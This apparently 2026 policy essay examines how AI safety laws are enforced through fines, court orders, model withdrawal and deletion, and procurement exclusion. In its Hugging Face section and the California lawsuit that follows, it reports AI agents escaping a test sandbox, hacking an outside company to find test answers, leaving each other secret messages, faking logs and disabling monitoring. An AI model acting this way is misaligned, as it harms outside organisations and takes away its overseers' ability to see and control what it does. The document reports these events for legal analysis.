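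The Commission also rarely imposes fines near the legal maximum. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Each fine was roughly 0.15% of the company's revenue in the previous year, although the law allows up to 10%. At that rate, the company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $30 million, and the Commission would need a 67% combined chance of fining it to deter a breach worth $20 million. These were different offences under a different law, and a serious safety breach might bring a much larger fine, but companies will base their expectations on the Commission's past fines.

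### Counting violations

A state can fine a company more than $1 million in total if the company committed more than one violation. If a company stands to gain $20 million and its combined chance of being fined is 0.24, the fines must total more than $83 million to deter it. That would take 84 violations in California, at $1 million each. It would take 29 in New York or Illinois, where the fine is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

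California's penalty clause does not specify what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether an attorney general could reach those numbers. Suppose a company skips a promised test, says in its transparency report that it followed its framework, and repeats the claim in a later statement. An attorney general could plausibly count three violations, with penalties of up to $3 million. If each day of non-compliance counted separately, the company would face up to $90 million after 90 days. The company would argue that skipping one test was a single violation.

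New York's higher amount for later violations raises a similar problem. If "subsequent" means any violation after the first, three violations in the same case could cost a company $7 million. If it means a violation after a court has already penalised the company, the same three could cost $3 million.

Uncertainty about how courts will count violations weakens deterrence. If a company's lawyers see a 10% chance that a court will count each day separately and a 90% chance that it will find a single violation, the expected maximum fine is $9.9 million, well short of the company's gain. Legislators could settle this by making each day, model or false statement a separate violation. New York already charges large developers by the day for failing to file a disclosure statement. Daily counting would suit a lasting safety breach, since the fine would grow with the company's head start, but it could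 produce absurd totals for a missing detail on a web page. The amount would then have to depend more on the severity of the violation.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Europe's first major fine over generative AI shows that enforcement can still go wrong after a regulator has detected a violation and decided to punish it. In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It accused the company of training the models behind ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, giving people too little information, failing to check users' ages and failing to tell the regulator about a data breach in March 2023. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

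In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the Garante's fine on OpenAI on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision, holding that the wrong authority had imposed the fine. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Under the GDPR, when a company operates across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment normally leads the case. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Garante opened its penalty proceedings in January 2024, and about three weeks later the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The Garante referred the continuing breaches to the Irish regulator but kept those it considered finished. The court held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland because the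 Garante had not yet made a final decision.

In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that the regulator may not be able to, because OpenAI had no Irish establishment when the conduct took place. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could set up a subsidiary just before the first fine and end all of those cases. If the Irish regulator then had no power over the earlier conduct, no authority could punish that conduct.

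The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Garante's decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the launch of generative AI. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the court ruled. Days earlier, a Luxembourg court had annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before setting it, though the court largely accepted that Amazon had broken the GDPR.

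The Amazon ruling is the more worrying precedent for the AI Act. Article 101 also requires the Commission to show intent or negligence and to keep the fine proportionate, so a fine could fail even when the breach is clear. The Italian problem cannot recur in the same form for general-purpose models, because only the Commission can fine their providers. It could recur for AI systems, where the AI Office's authority depends on whether the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model. For example, if a developer bought a start-up whose product ran on the developer's model, a national authority might have to pass a pending case to the AI Office.

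In the formula, v includes the chance that courts uphold a fine, so if a company expects half of all fines to be overturned on appeal, the fine needed to deter it doubles.

### Clearview AI and unpaid fines

A fine that is not overturned can still go unpaid. Clearview AI, an American company, collected photos of faces from the internet and built a search tool that it markets mainly to police. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) put the total fines from France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands at nearly €100 million. According to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*, the company had not paid them and had not contested most of the decisions. It has no physical presence in the EU, so the authorities there have little to seize.

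The Dutch case against Clearview shows that a further penalty adds little when a company does not intend to pay the first. TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces* reported a fine of $33.7 million, with up to $5.6 million more if the company did not stop. Clearview had not objected to the decision and so had lost its right to appeal. The Dutch authority also put pressure on companies within its reach, warning those in the Netherlands that using Clearview's services was illegal.

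Clearview did contest its penalty in Britain. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes how the UK's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' images. Clearview appealed, and the dispute over the Commissioner's authority reached the Upper Tribunal, which ruled largely for the Commissioner in October 2025. In December the tribunal let Clearview take the case to the Court of Appeal. In October 2026, more than four years after the fine, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported the company's arguments that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

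Clearview could not ignore American courts so easily, and in 2024 it settled privacy lawsuits in Illinois in a deal that lawyers estimated could be worth more than $50 million. In October 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose Clearview's executives to prison. A criminal conviction would be harder to ignore than a fine, because many executives would want to avoid arrest when travelling.

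To account for such cases, the formula should also include the chance of collecting the fine. For Clearview in the EU, that chance has been close to zero, so the size of the fine hardly matters. The chance is much higher for the largest AI developers, which have European offices, customers and revenue to lose. A company that releases a powerful model from outside the EU and earns little there is closer to Clearview's position. Releasing the model's weights freely would make this worse, because Europeans could keep using the model even if its developer never paid.

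### Tariffs and federal preemption

Pressure from the US government could make regulators less willing to impose fines. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under EU competition law over its advertising technology, and President Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs on European goods. Such threats raise the economic cost of fining an AI developer, though they leave the maximum fine unchanged. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so an additional tariff of one percentage point could cost importers about €5 billion. The largest fine under Article 101 of the AI Act on a company with $20 billion in revenue would be about a tenth of that.

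The Commission could respond by opening fewer cases, which lowers v, or by choosing smaller fines, which lowers F. Smaller fines are harder for outsiders to notice, because the rules on gravity and proportionality give the Commission a lot of discretion. A company that expects American support would then see less risk in breaking the rules than the 3% ceiling suggests.

The state penalties face a more direct threat from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, which, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, made an exception for data centres. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by passing a federal law that takes precedence (preemption), and courts can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress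 to preempt state AI laws, and that the California and New York acts would remain in force until Congress or the courts intervened. Illinois passed its law that summer despite the administration's opposition.

The prospect of federal preemption can weaken a state penalty before Congress acts. Suppose a company puts the combined chance of a penalty at 0.24, but also sees a 40% chance that Congress will cancel the state law before the attorney general wins a case. The combined chance falls to about 0.14, and the fine needed to deter a $20 million breach rises from $83 million to about $139 million. This effect depends largely on whether the federal law would also cancel penalties for earlier violations. If it preserved them, companies would still be liable for violations committed while the state law was in force.

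## Court orders, product withdrawal and loss of profits

Sanctions other than fines can hurt a developer even where the fines are small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for breaking the developer's own safety framework. If that developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, a court order that kept its products off the market for one day would cost it about $137 million in revenue. Governments can also require new safeguards, make a company delete a model, or take away the profits it made by breaking the law.

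### Article 93, from dialogue to recall

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change how a provider runs or sells a general-purpose model, for example if an AI Office evaluation finds that the model gives detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, a formal exchange with the provider about the problem and how to fix it, though it may skip this step. During the dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments, such as adding a filter within 30 days and paying outside experts to retest the model. The Commission can then make these commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

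If the provider offers nothing useful, the Commission can request measures. It can ask any provider to meet its basic duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the pathogen case, a restriction might limit the model to vetted laboratories. Withdrawal would stop the company supplying it to new customers, and a recall would also take it away from existing ones. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine under Article 101.

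The Commission's power to demand safeguards depends on the evaluation, so it has no basis for requiring a filter if the evaluators miss the pathogen problem. Breaking a binding commitment is not expressly a ground for a fine under Article 101, although it is under the Digital Services Act. The Commission might therefore have to argue that the company had infringed the AI Act in some other way, or start again by requesting the measure. Commitments with dates and test scores would make either course easier. Christoph expects providers to treat vague assurances as a sign that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

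### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main American case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The models ran in a "sandbox", an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service that fetched software from public sites.

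The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials, in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and at least one other was unreleased.

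Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents (copies of the models acting on their own) had left secret messages for each other inside OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, shut it down and told the FBI. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until days later, and it announced the link on 21 July 2026. If OpenAI had kept quiet, investigators would probably have found it much harder to trace the attack to its models.

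### Why California's reporting law did not apply

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Because nobody had died or been injured, the only remaining category was for models that deceive their developers. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and KQED reported that the exclusion covered OpenAI's evaluation.

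That reading is debatable. OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking, but the faked logs and secret messages were not part of it. The state would also have had to show a materially greater risk of mass casualties or enormous property damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

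Most of what the public learned came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators whom OpenAI chose to let in. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research studied the incident, but OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity starting on 26 June, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

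State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. A shutdown switch would have done little during an attack OpenAI had not noticed, but auditors might have found the weak sandbox beforehand. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and now want the state to strengthen SB 53.

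### From a warning letter to a lawsuit

Other states acted before California did. On 3 August, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop its hacking evaluations until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter could not force OpenAI to stop the evaluations, but the attorneys general warned that failing to preserve records could bring sanctions in a later lawsuit. Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

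California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, which in California law is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

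California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that swarms of agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

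Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstruction, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. So although the public knew about the attack and whose models had carried it out, the state still lacked the evidence to judge how far OpenAI was at fault. A lawsuit helps because a judge can order a defendant to produce documents and punish it for refusing.

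OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it and would keep working with Bonta's office. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on agents and more isolated test environments. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

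### Why the state used older laws

The cover of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to act against a public nuisance. He brought neither claim under SB 53, although some of the allegations resemble violations of it. SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks and for making false statements about catastrophic risk. One violation can cost $1 million, as much as 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law at the reported $2,500 each.

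One plausible reason for this choice is that SB 53 would require the state to link the faulty sandbox to a specific promise in OpenAI's published framework, or to show that a false statement concerned catastrophic risk. Another is that SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, while the older laws let a judge order the company to change its practices. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as unfair competition.

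A loss of control that hurts nobody is a chance to fix the problem before a worse one happens. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its loss of control to the state, so officials had to start from public announcements and then fight for the records. A better definition of a reportable incident would cover any case where a model escapes its developer's control and enters another organisation's systems. That would bring in far more reports, some trivial, but OpenAI's own count of over 80 suggests the number would be manageable.

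### What a judge could order

According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), California's suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks civil penalties, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement).

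To win an order about future conduct, the state will need to show that the danger continues. OpenAI can point to its new safeguards. Bonta's reply draws on the company's own publications, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's argument that every major lab has the same problem may also help the state, because it implies that nobody has solved the problem.

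The nuisance claim is less certain. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could answer that the attack harmed a few organisations, while the wider community has faced only a risk. Nuisance cases can also be very slow. Santa Clara County and other Californian local governments sued lead paint makers in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019.

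The wording of a court order matters because a judge can punish a company for disobeying it only if the terms are clear. OpenAI could argue for years about whether its monitoring was "adequate", but an order barring test models from reaching any machine with internet access would be easy to understand and fairly easy to check. Industry practice gives little guidance on what counts as adequate. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many leading companies mainly use other AI systems to watch their test models, or restrain them with written instructions.

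The civil penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted misleading statements to the public, there could be thousands of violations or more. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted a vast number of separate communications.

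Disgorgement, which requires a company to surrender its profits from wrongdoing, is a weak deterrent when punishment is uncertain. Suppose a company gains $20 million by skipping a safeguard and has a 0.24 chance of being caught and losing in court. If it has to give up the whole gain when it loses, its expected loss is $4.8 million, and it still comes out $15.2 million ahead on average. In such cases, disgorgement deters only if the court adds a penalty. The court would also have to work out which profits came from unsafe testing. OpenAI, for example, sells access to models, and its accounts would not show how much it earned by having a weaker sandbox.

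### The suit against five developers

In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs in the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

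The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from systems they do not understand or control. They list incidents at several companies, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

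Unlike an attorney general, private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law, and they must have lost money or property to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to an unfair practice. The four groups may meet it, but they would still have to persuade a judge to supervise much of an industry under a general ban on unfair business practices.

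Their suit has one advantage over California's because it could lead to an order covering all five developers. An order against OpenAI alone would help its rivals, which could keep testing as before while OpenAI rebuilt its sandbox. Even an order covering all five would not bind developers in other countries.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. Lawyers often call this "algorithmic disgorgement" because the company gives up the product of its misconduct rather than the profits.

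The best-known example of a company having to delete its AI models is the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, whose photo app, Ever, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied the technology and had kept photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete the photos, the facial data derived from them, and the models and algorithms developed with them. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deceptive practice. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete images and the algorithms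 developed from them.

Deleting a model works best as a sanction when the breach involves its training data. If a company trained a face-recognition model on photos it had no right to use, deleting the model removes most of what the company gained. If the company skipped a safety test, the model may be sound, and a judge would hesitate to destroy something worth billions of dollars over a test the company could still run. Even a data violation is hard to punish with deletion if it affects a tiny part of a large model's training set. Reliably removing the influence of that data usually means retraining the model.

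A company ordered to delete a model can also hide a copy, because the model is a file and the regulator must largely rely on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted every version. Even if it does delete them all, its engineers keep what they have learned, and newer models may already have been trained on the old model's output.

FTC orders can also change with the administration. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing President Trump's plan for AI.

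### Blocks in Italy and the June 2026 withdrawal

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted much faster than the courts. In February 2023 it ordered the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data. At the end of March it issued a similar order against OpenAI, which responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data for training.

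The Garante's block led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. The regulator fined the company over the same product twenty months after the block, but a court annulled the fine in 2026. The block was more effective partly because it took effect before OpenAI could finish an appeal, and partly because the company lost customers every day until it complied.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT also disrupted users' work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the coding output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that bypass internet restrictions. The quick recovery suggests that the harm was brief, but also that many people evaded the block.

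The United States has taken models off the market even faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls normally require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. A June executive order had called for a voluntary arrangement to let the government see top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

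Officials did not have to prove in court that Anthropic had broken a safety duty, which made the action quick but limits its value as a deterrent. Export controls do not depend on whether a developer has followed its framework or reported its incidents, so doing both may give a company no protection from them.

### Users, downloaded weights and internal models

The table compares where each kind of order would have an effect.

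| Order | Model running on the developer's servers | Weights that people have already downloaded | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 withdrawal or recall | Yes, for customers in the EU | No practical effect on private copies | No |
| Court order on testing, as California wants | Only if the order covers it | No | Yes |
| Order to delete a model | Yes | No | Yes, if the company deletes every copy |
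| National block, as in Italy | Yes, except for users who evade it | No | No |

Withdrawal is a powerful sanction against companies that earn their money by selling access to a model. In the earlier example of a $500 million head start, the sanction had to cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue about $2.1 billion. The developer would lose that much in a little over 15 days without any sales. If the EU accounted for a fifth of its revenue, an EU withdrawal would have to last about 76 days. Both periods would have to be somewhat longer in practice, because the company would save on computing while its service was off.

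An authority will hesitate to order a product's withdrawal when hospitals, schools and businesses depend on it, so developers may reasonably doubt that it will. Narrower orders are easier to use. The Commission could restrict only the model's dangerous functions, or delay the next release without cutting off existing customers.

A court or regulator cannot recall model weights once a developer has published them. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the company had already released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download. A regulator could ask hosting sites to remove the weights, but copies would remain on private computers around the world, so only action before release can keep an open model out of circulation.

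Withdrawal also doesn't work against unreleased models, and at least one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Forcing OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT would have cut off millions of users while the test model kept running. The AI Act largely excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A court order on testing, like the one California wants, could cover this work. To enforce it, the court would probably need an independent monitor with access to the company's logs, since OpenAI's agents had faked some of their logs and the company had missed the attack for days.

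## Exclusion from public contracts

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. In June 2025 the US Defense Department signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and civilian agencies and state governments buy chatbots and coding tools from the same few companies. Excluding a developer from public contracts is easier than withdrawing its model, because hospitals and businesses can keep using the product. Exclusion also costs the developer less, because private customers can keep buying.

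### How the United States excludes a supplier

*Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation sets the rules for excluding contractors from most federal purchases. Agencies may buy only from "responsible" contractors. Debarment excludes a contractor for a fixed term, and suspension excludes it while a case is pending. Agencies may use either only to protect the government, not to punish. The test is therefore "present responsibility", or whether the government can trust the company now.

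The regulation has never defined that term, although a commenter asked for a definition during the revision described in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025). Officials instead weigh a long list of factors, including whether the company had proper controls at the time, reported the problem promptly, cooperated with investigators and disciplined the people responsible.

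When an agency learns that an AI supplier lied about its safety tests, it refers the matter to its suspending and debarring official, who checks whether the regulation lists a cause for debarment that applies. The causes include a conviction or civil judgment for fraud or false statements, a serious breach of a government contract, and anything else serious enough to affect the company's present responsibility. Once the official sends a notice of proposed debarment, the company generally cannot win new federal contracts. The company has 30 days to reply, and if it raises a genuine dispute about the facts, it can bring a lawyer and witnesses to a hearing. Unless a court has already ruled, the agency must show that the cause more likely than not exists.

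If the official debars the company, the agency lists it in the System for Award Management, an online database that contracting officers check before every award. The exclusion covers the whole executive branch and generally lasts no more than three years. The official can shorten it if, for example, the company changes its management. A company that thinks the decision is unlawful can sue in federal court.

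Suspension is quicker than debarment because the official needs only "adequate evidence" and the company can respond afterwards. A suspension ends after 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask for more time, unless legal proceedings have begun.

Exclusion rules help with breaches that are hard to prove, because once the agency has established a ground for exclusion, the company must show that it is responsible enough to hold public contracts. For example, an agency might prove from a leaked email that a developer skipped one test, and the developer would then have to open its records to show that the rest of its safety work was sound.

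The exceptions are wide, however. Agencies may continue existing contracts, and the head of an agency can approve new ones for a "compelling reason". Other contractors may not give an excluded company subcontracts worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products. A developer whose standard model reaches agencies through a cloud company might therefore keep much of its federal business. The regulation also does not cover "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract that the Pentagon used for its 2025 deal with OpenAI.

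The Trump administration is rewriting the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), but the exclusion rules have changed little so far. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has had its staff follow a new model text since November 2025 (GSA, 2025). The model text keeps the numbering of Subpart 9.4, and most of the changes to the provisions on the effect of a listing replace "shall" with "must". The formal proposal, published on 18 September 2026, gives no date for a final rule, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

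### Self-cleaning in Europe and Britain's empty list

In the EU, under Article 57 of Directive 2014/24, each public buyer decides whether to exclude a company from each tender. Buyers must exclude a company if a final judgment has convicted it of certain crimes, such as corruption, fraud or money laundering, or if a final ruling has found that it owes taxes. Other grounds are optional unless national law makes them compulsory. They include grave professional misconduct, serious failures under an earlier public contract, and serious misrepresentation in a bid.

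A company can avoid exclusion through "self-cleaning", which means paying or promising compensation for the harm, explaining what happened while actively cooperating with investigators, and taking concrete steps to prevent a repeat, such as replacing managers or adding controls. Buyers must consider this evidence and give reasons if they reject it.

Self-cleaning weakens the deterrent. A developer that saves $20 million by skipping tests can wait until someone catches it, spend $5 million on a new testing team, and resume bidding. At the combined chance of 0.24 used earlier, the expected cost is $1.2 million plus any contracts it loses in the meantime. But self-cleaning also gives the company a reason to hand over its records, which a fine does not. For failures that only the company can fully explain, that information may be worth more than a harsher penalty.

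Britain has a central debarment list under the Procurement Act 2023. According to Local Government Lawyer, a public body that excludes a supplier on one of the relevant grounds must tell the government within 30 days. A minister may then investigate, and the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance debarment* (2025) states that no supplier can be listed without an investigation. The Debarment Review Service handles most cases, and a separate unit handles those involving national security. Public bodies must reject a supplier listed on a mandatory ground and may reject one listed on a discretionary ground.

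| Step | United States | EU Directive 2014/24 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Listed causes and a catch-all | Mandatory and optional grounds | Mandatory and discretionary grounds |
| Notice | Written notice, 30 days to reply | Supplier may offer evidence of self-cleaning | Minister notifies the supplier of an investigation |
| Decision | One official, for the executive branch | Each buyer, for each tender | Minister, for public bodies generally |
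| Listing | System for Award Management | No EU-wide list under the Directive | Central debarment list |
| Duration | Generally up to 3 years | Up to 5 years from a conviction, or 3 from the event for optional grounds | Until the ground is due to lapse, normally 5 years after the event |
| Appeal | Federal court | National review body or court | Court, which can pause the listing |
| Return | End of term, or earlier on request | Self-cleaning, or end of term | End of term, or application for removal |

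The British rules took effect in February 2025. In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence (2026) reported in response to a freedom of information request that the list was still empty. Investigations take time, so the empty list does not prove that the system has failed. But companies have no past cases from which to estimate their chances of being listed.

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's three procurement directives with a single regulation. Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) predicts more automated checks of exclusion grounds, which would make it harder for a supplier excluded in one country to go unnoticed in another. Such checks can find recorded problems such as convictions or tax debts, but not a skipped safety test that no authority has recorded.

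### Whether breaking an AI duty is a ground

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not list exclusion from public contracts among their penalties, and neither do the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models. The Act's closest provision is Article 26, which will forbid public authorities from using high-risk AI systems that are missing from the EU's database. That rule covers products such as recruitment software, but not the models they are built on.

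Some bills would exclude AI suppliers for who they are rather than for breaking a safety duty. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in the US Congress in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying AI from companies controlled by foreign adversaries such as China, with some exceptions. In the EU, the proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 would add exclusion grounds for high-risk suppliers, according to a survey of pending legislation by the Austrian Ministry of Justice (2026). Neither proposal would exclude a French or American developer for hiding a serious incident.

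An agency that wanted to exclude a developer for a safety breach would therefore have to rely on the general grounds. In the United States, the easiest case is a false public statement. If California won a judgment against a developer for lying about how it manages catastrophic risk, the agency could cite the federal list of grounds, which includes a "civil judgment" for "making false statements". The regulation defines a civil judgment to include a settlement that creates liability, so a developer that settled might still be excluded.

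Excluding a developer for skipping an internal review is harder to justify, because breaking one's own framework is not a listed cause. The agency would have to rely on the catch-all ground, and the developer would reply that a missed review does not make it an untrustworthy supplier. A late transparency report would almost certainly be too minor to justify exclusion.

In theory, a federal official could suspend OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack before California's lawsuit ends. The state's complaint is only an allegation, but OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times might count as adequate evidence. The official would still have to conclude that the government needed immediate protection, and an administration that signed a safety accord with the company in September has little reason to do so.

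In the EU, the most suitable ground for excluding a developer is grave professional misconduct. In *Forposta* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that the term covers wrongful conduct that damages a company's professional credibility, and that "grave" normally implies intent or fairly serious negligence. Fines under Article 101 of the AI Act have a similar threshold, so a Commission decision that a developer had deliberately misled the AI Office would give public buyers most of what they need to exclude it, though a decision that its summary of training data was late probably would not.

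A public buyer can also exclude a developer before any authority has ruled, if it can prove the misconduct by appropriate means. Few buyers could prove it. A city council buying a chatbot, for example, has no access to the developer's test logs and no budget for a legal fight over them.

Companies that hide a breach well benefit from the time limits. The three-year limit on exclusion for optional grounds runs from "the relevant event". In *Vossloh Laeis* (2018), a cartel case, the Court of Justice counted the three years from the competition authority's decision, which came years after the cartel began. By analogy, a developer fined in 2030 for a test it skipped in 2027 might face exclusion until 2033. If nobody investigated, the period would probably end in 2030, three years after the skipped test.

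Britain has no frontier AI statute, but its procurement law may have the most suitable ground for exclusion. Its definition of professional misconduct includes a serious breach of ethical or professional standards that apply to the supplier, even if those standards are not mandatory. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, several leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A minister could argue that a company that secretly ignored its framework had broken such a standard. The company would answer that a political pledge is not a professional standard, and no court has ruled on the question.

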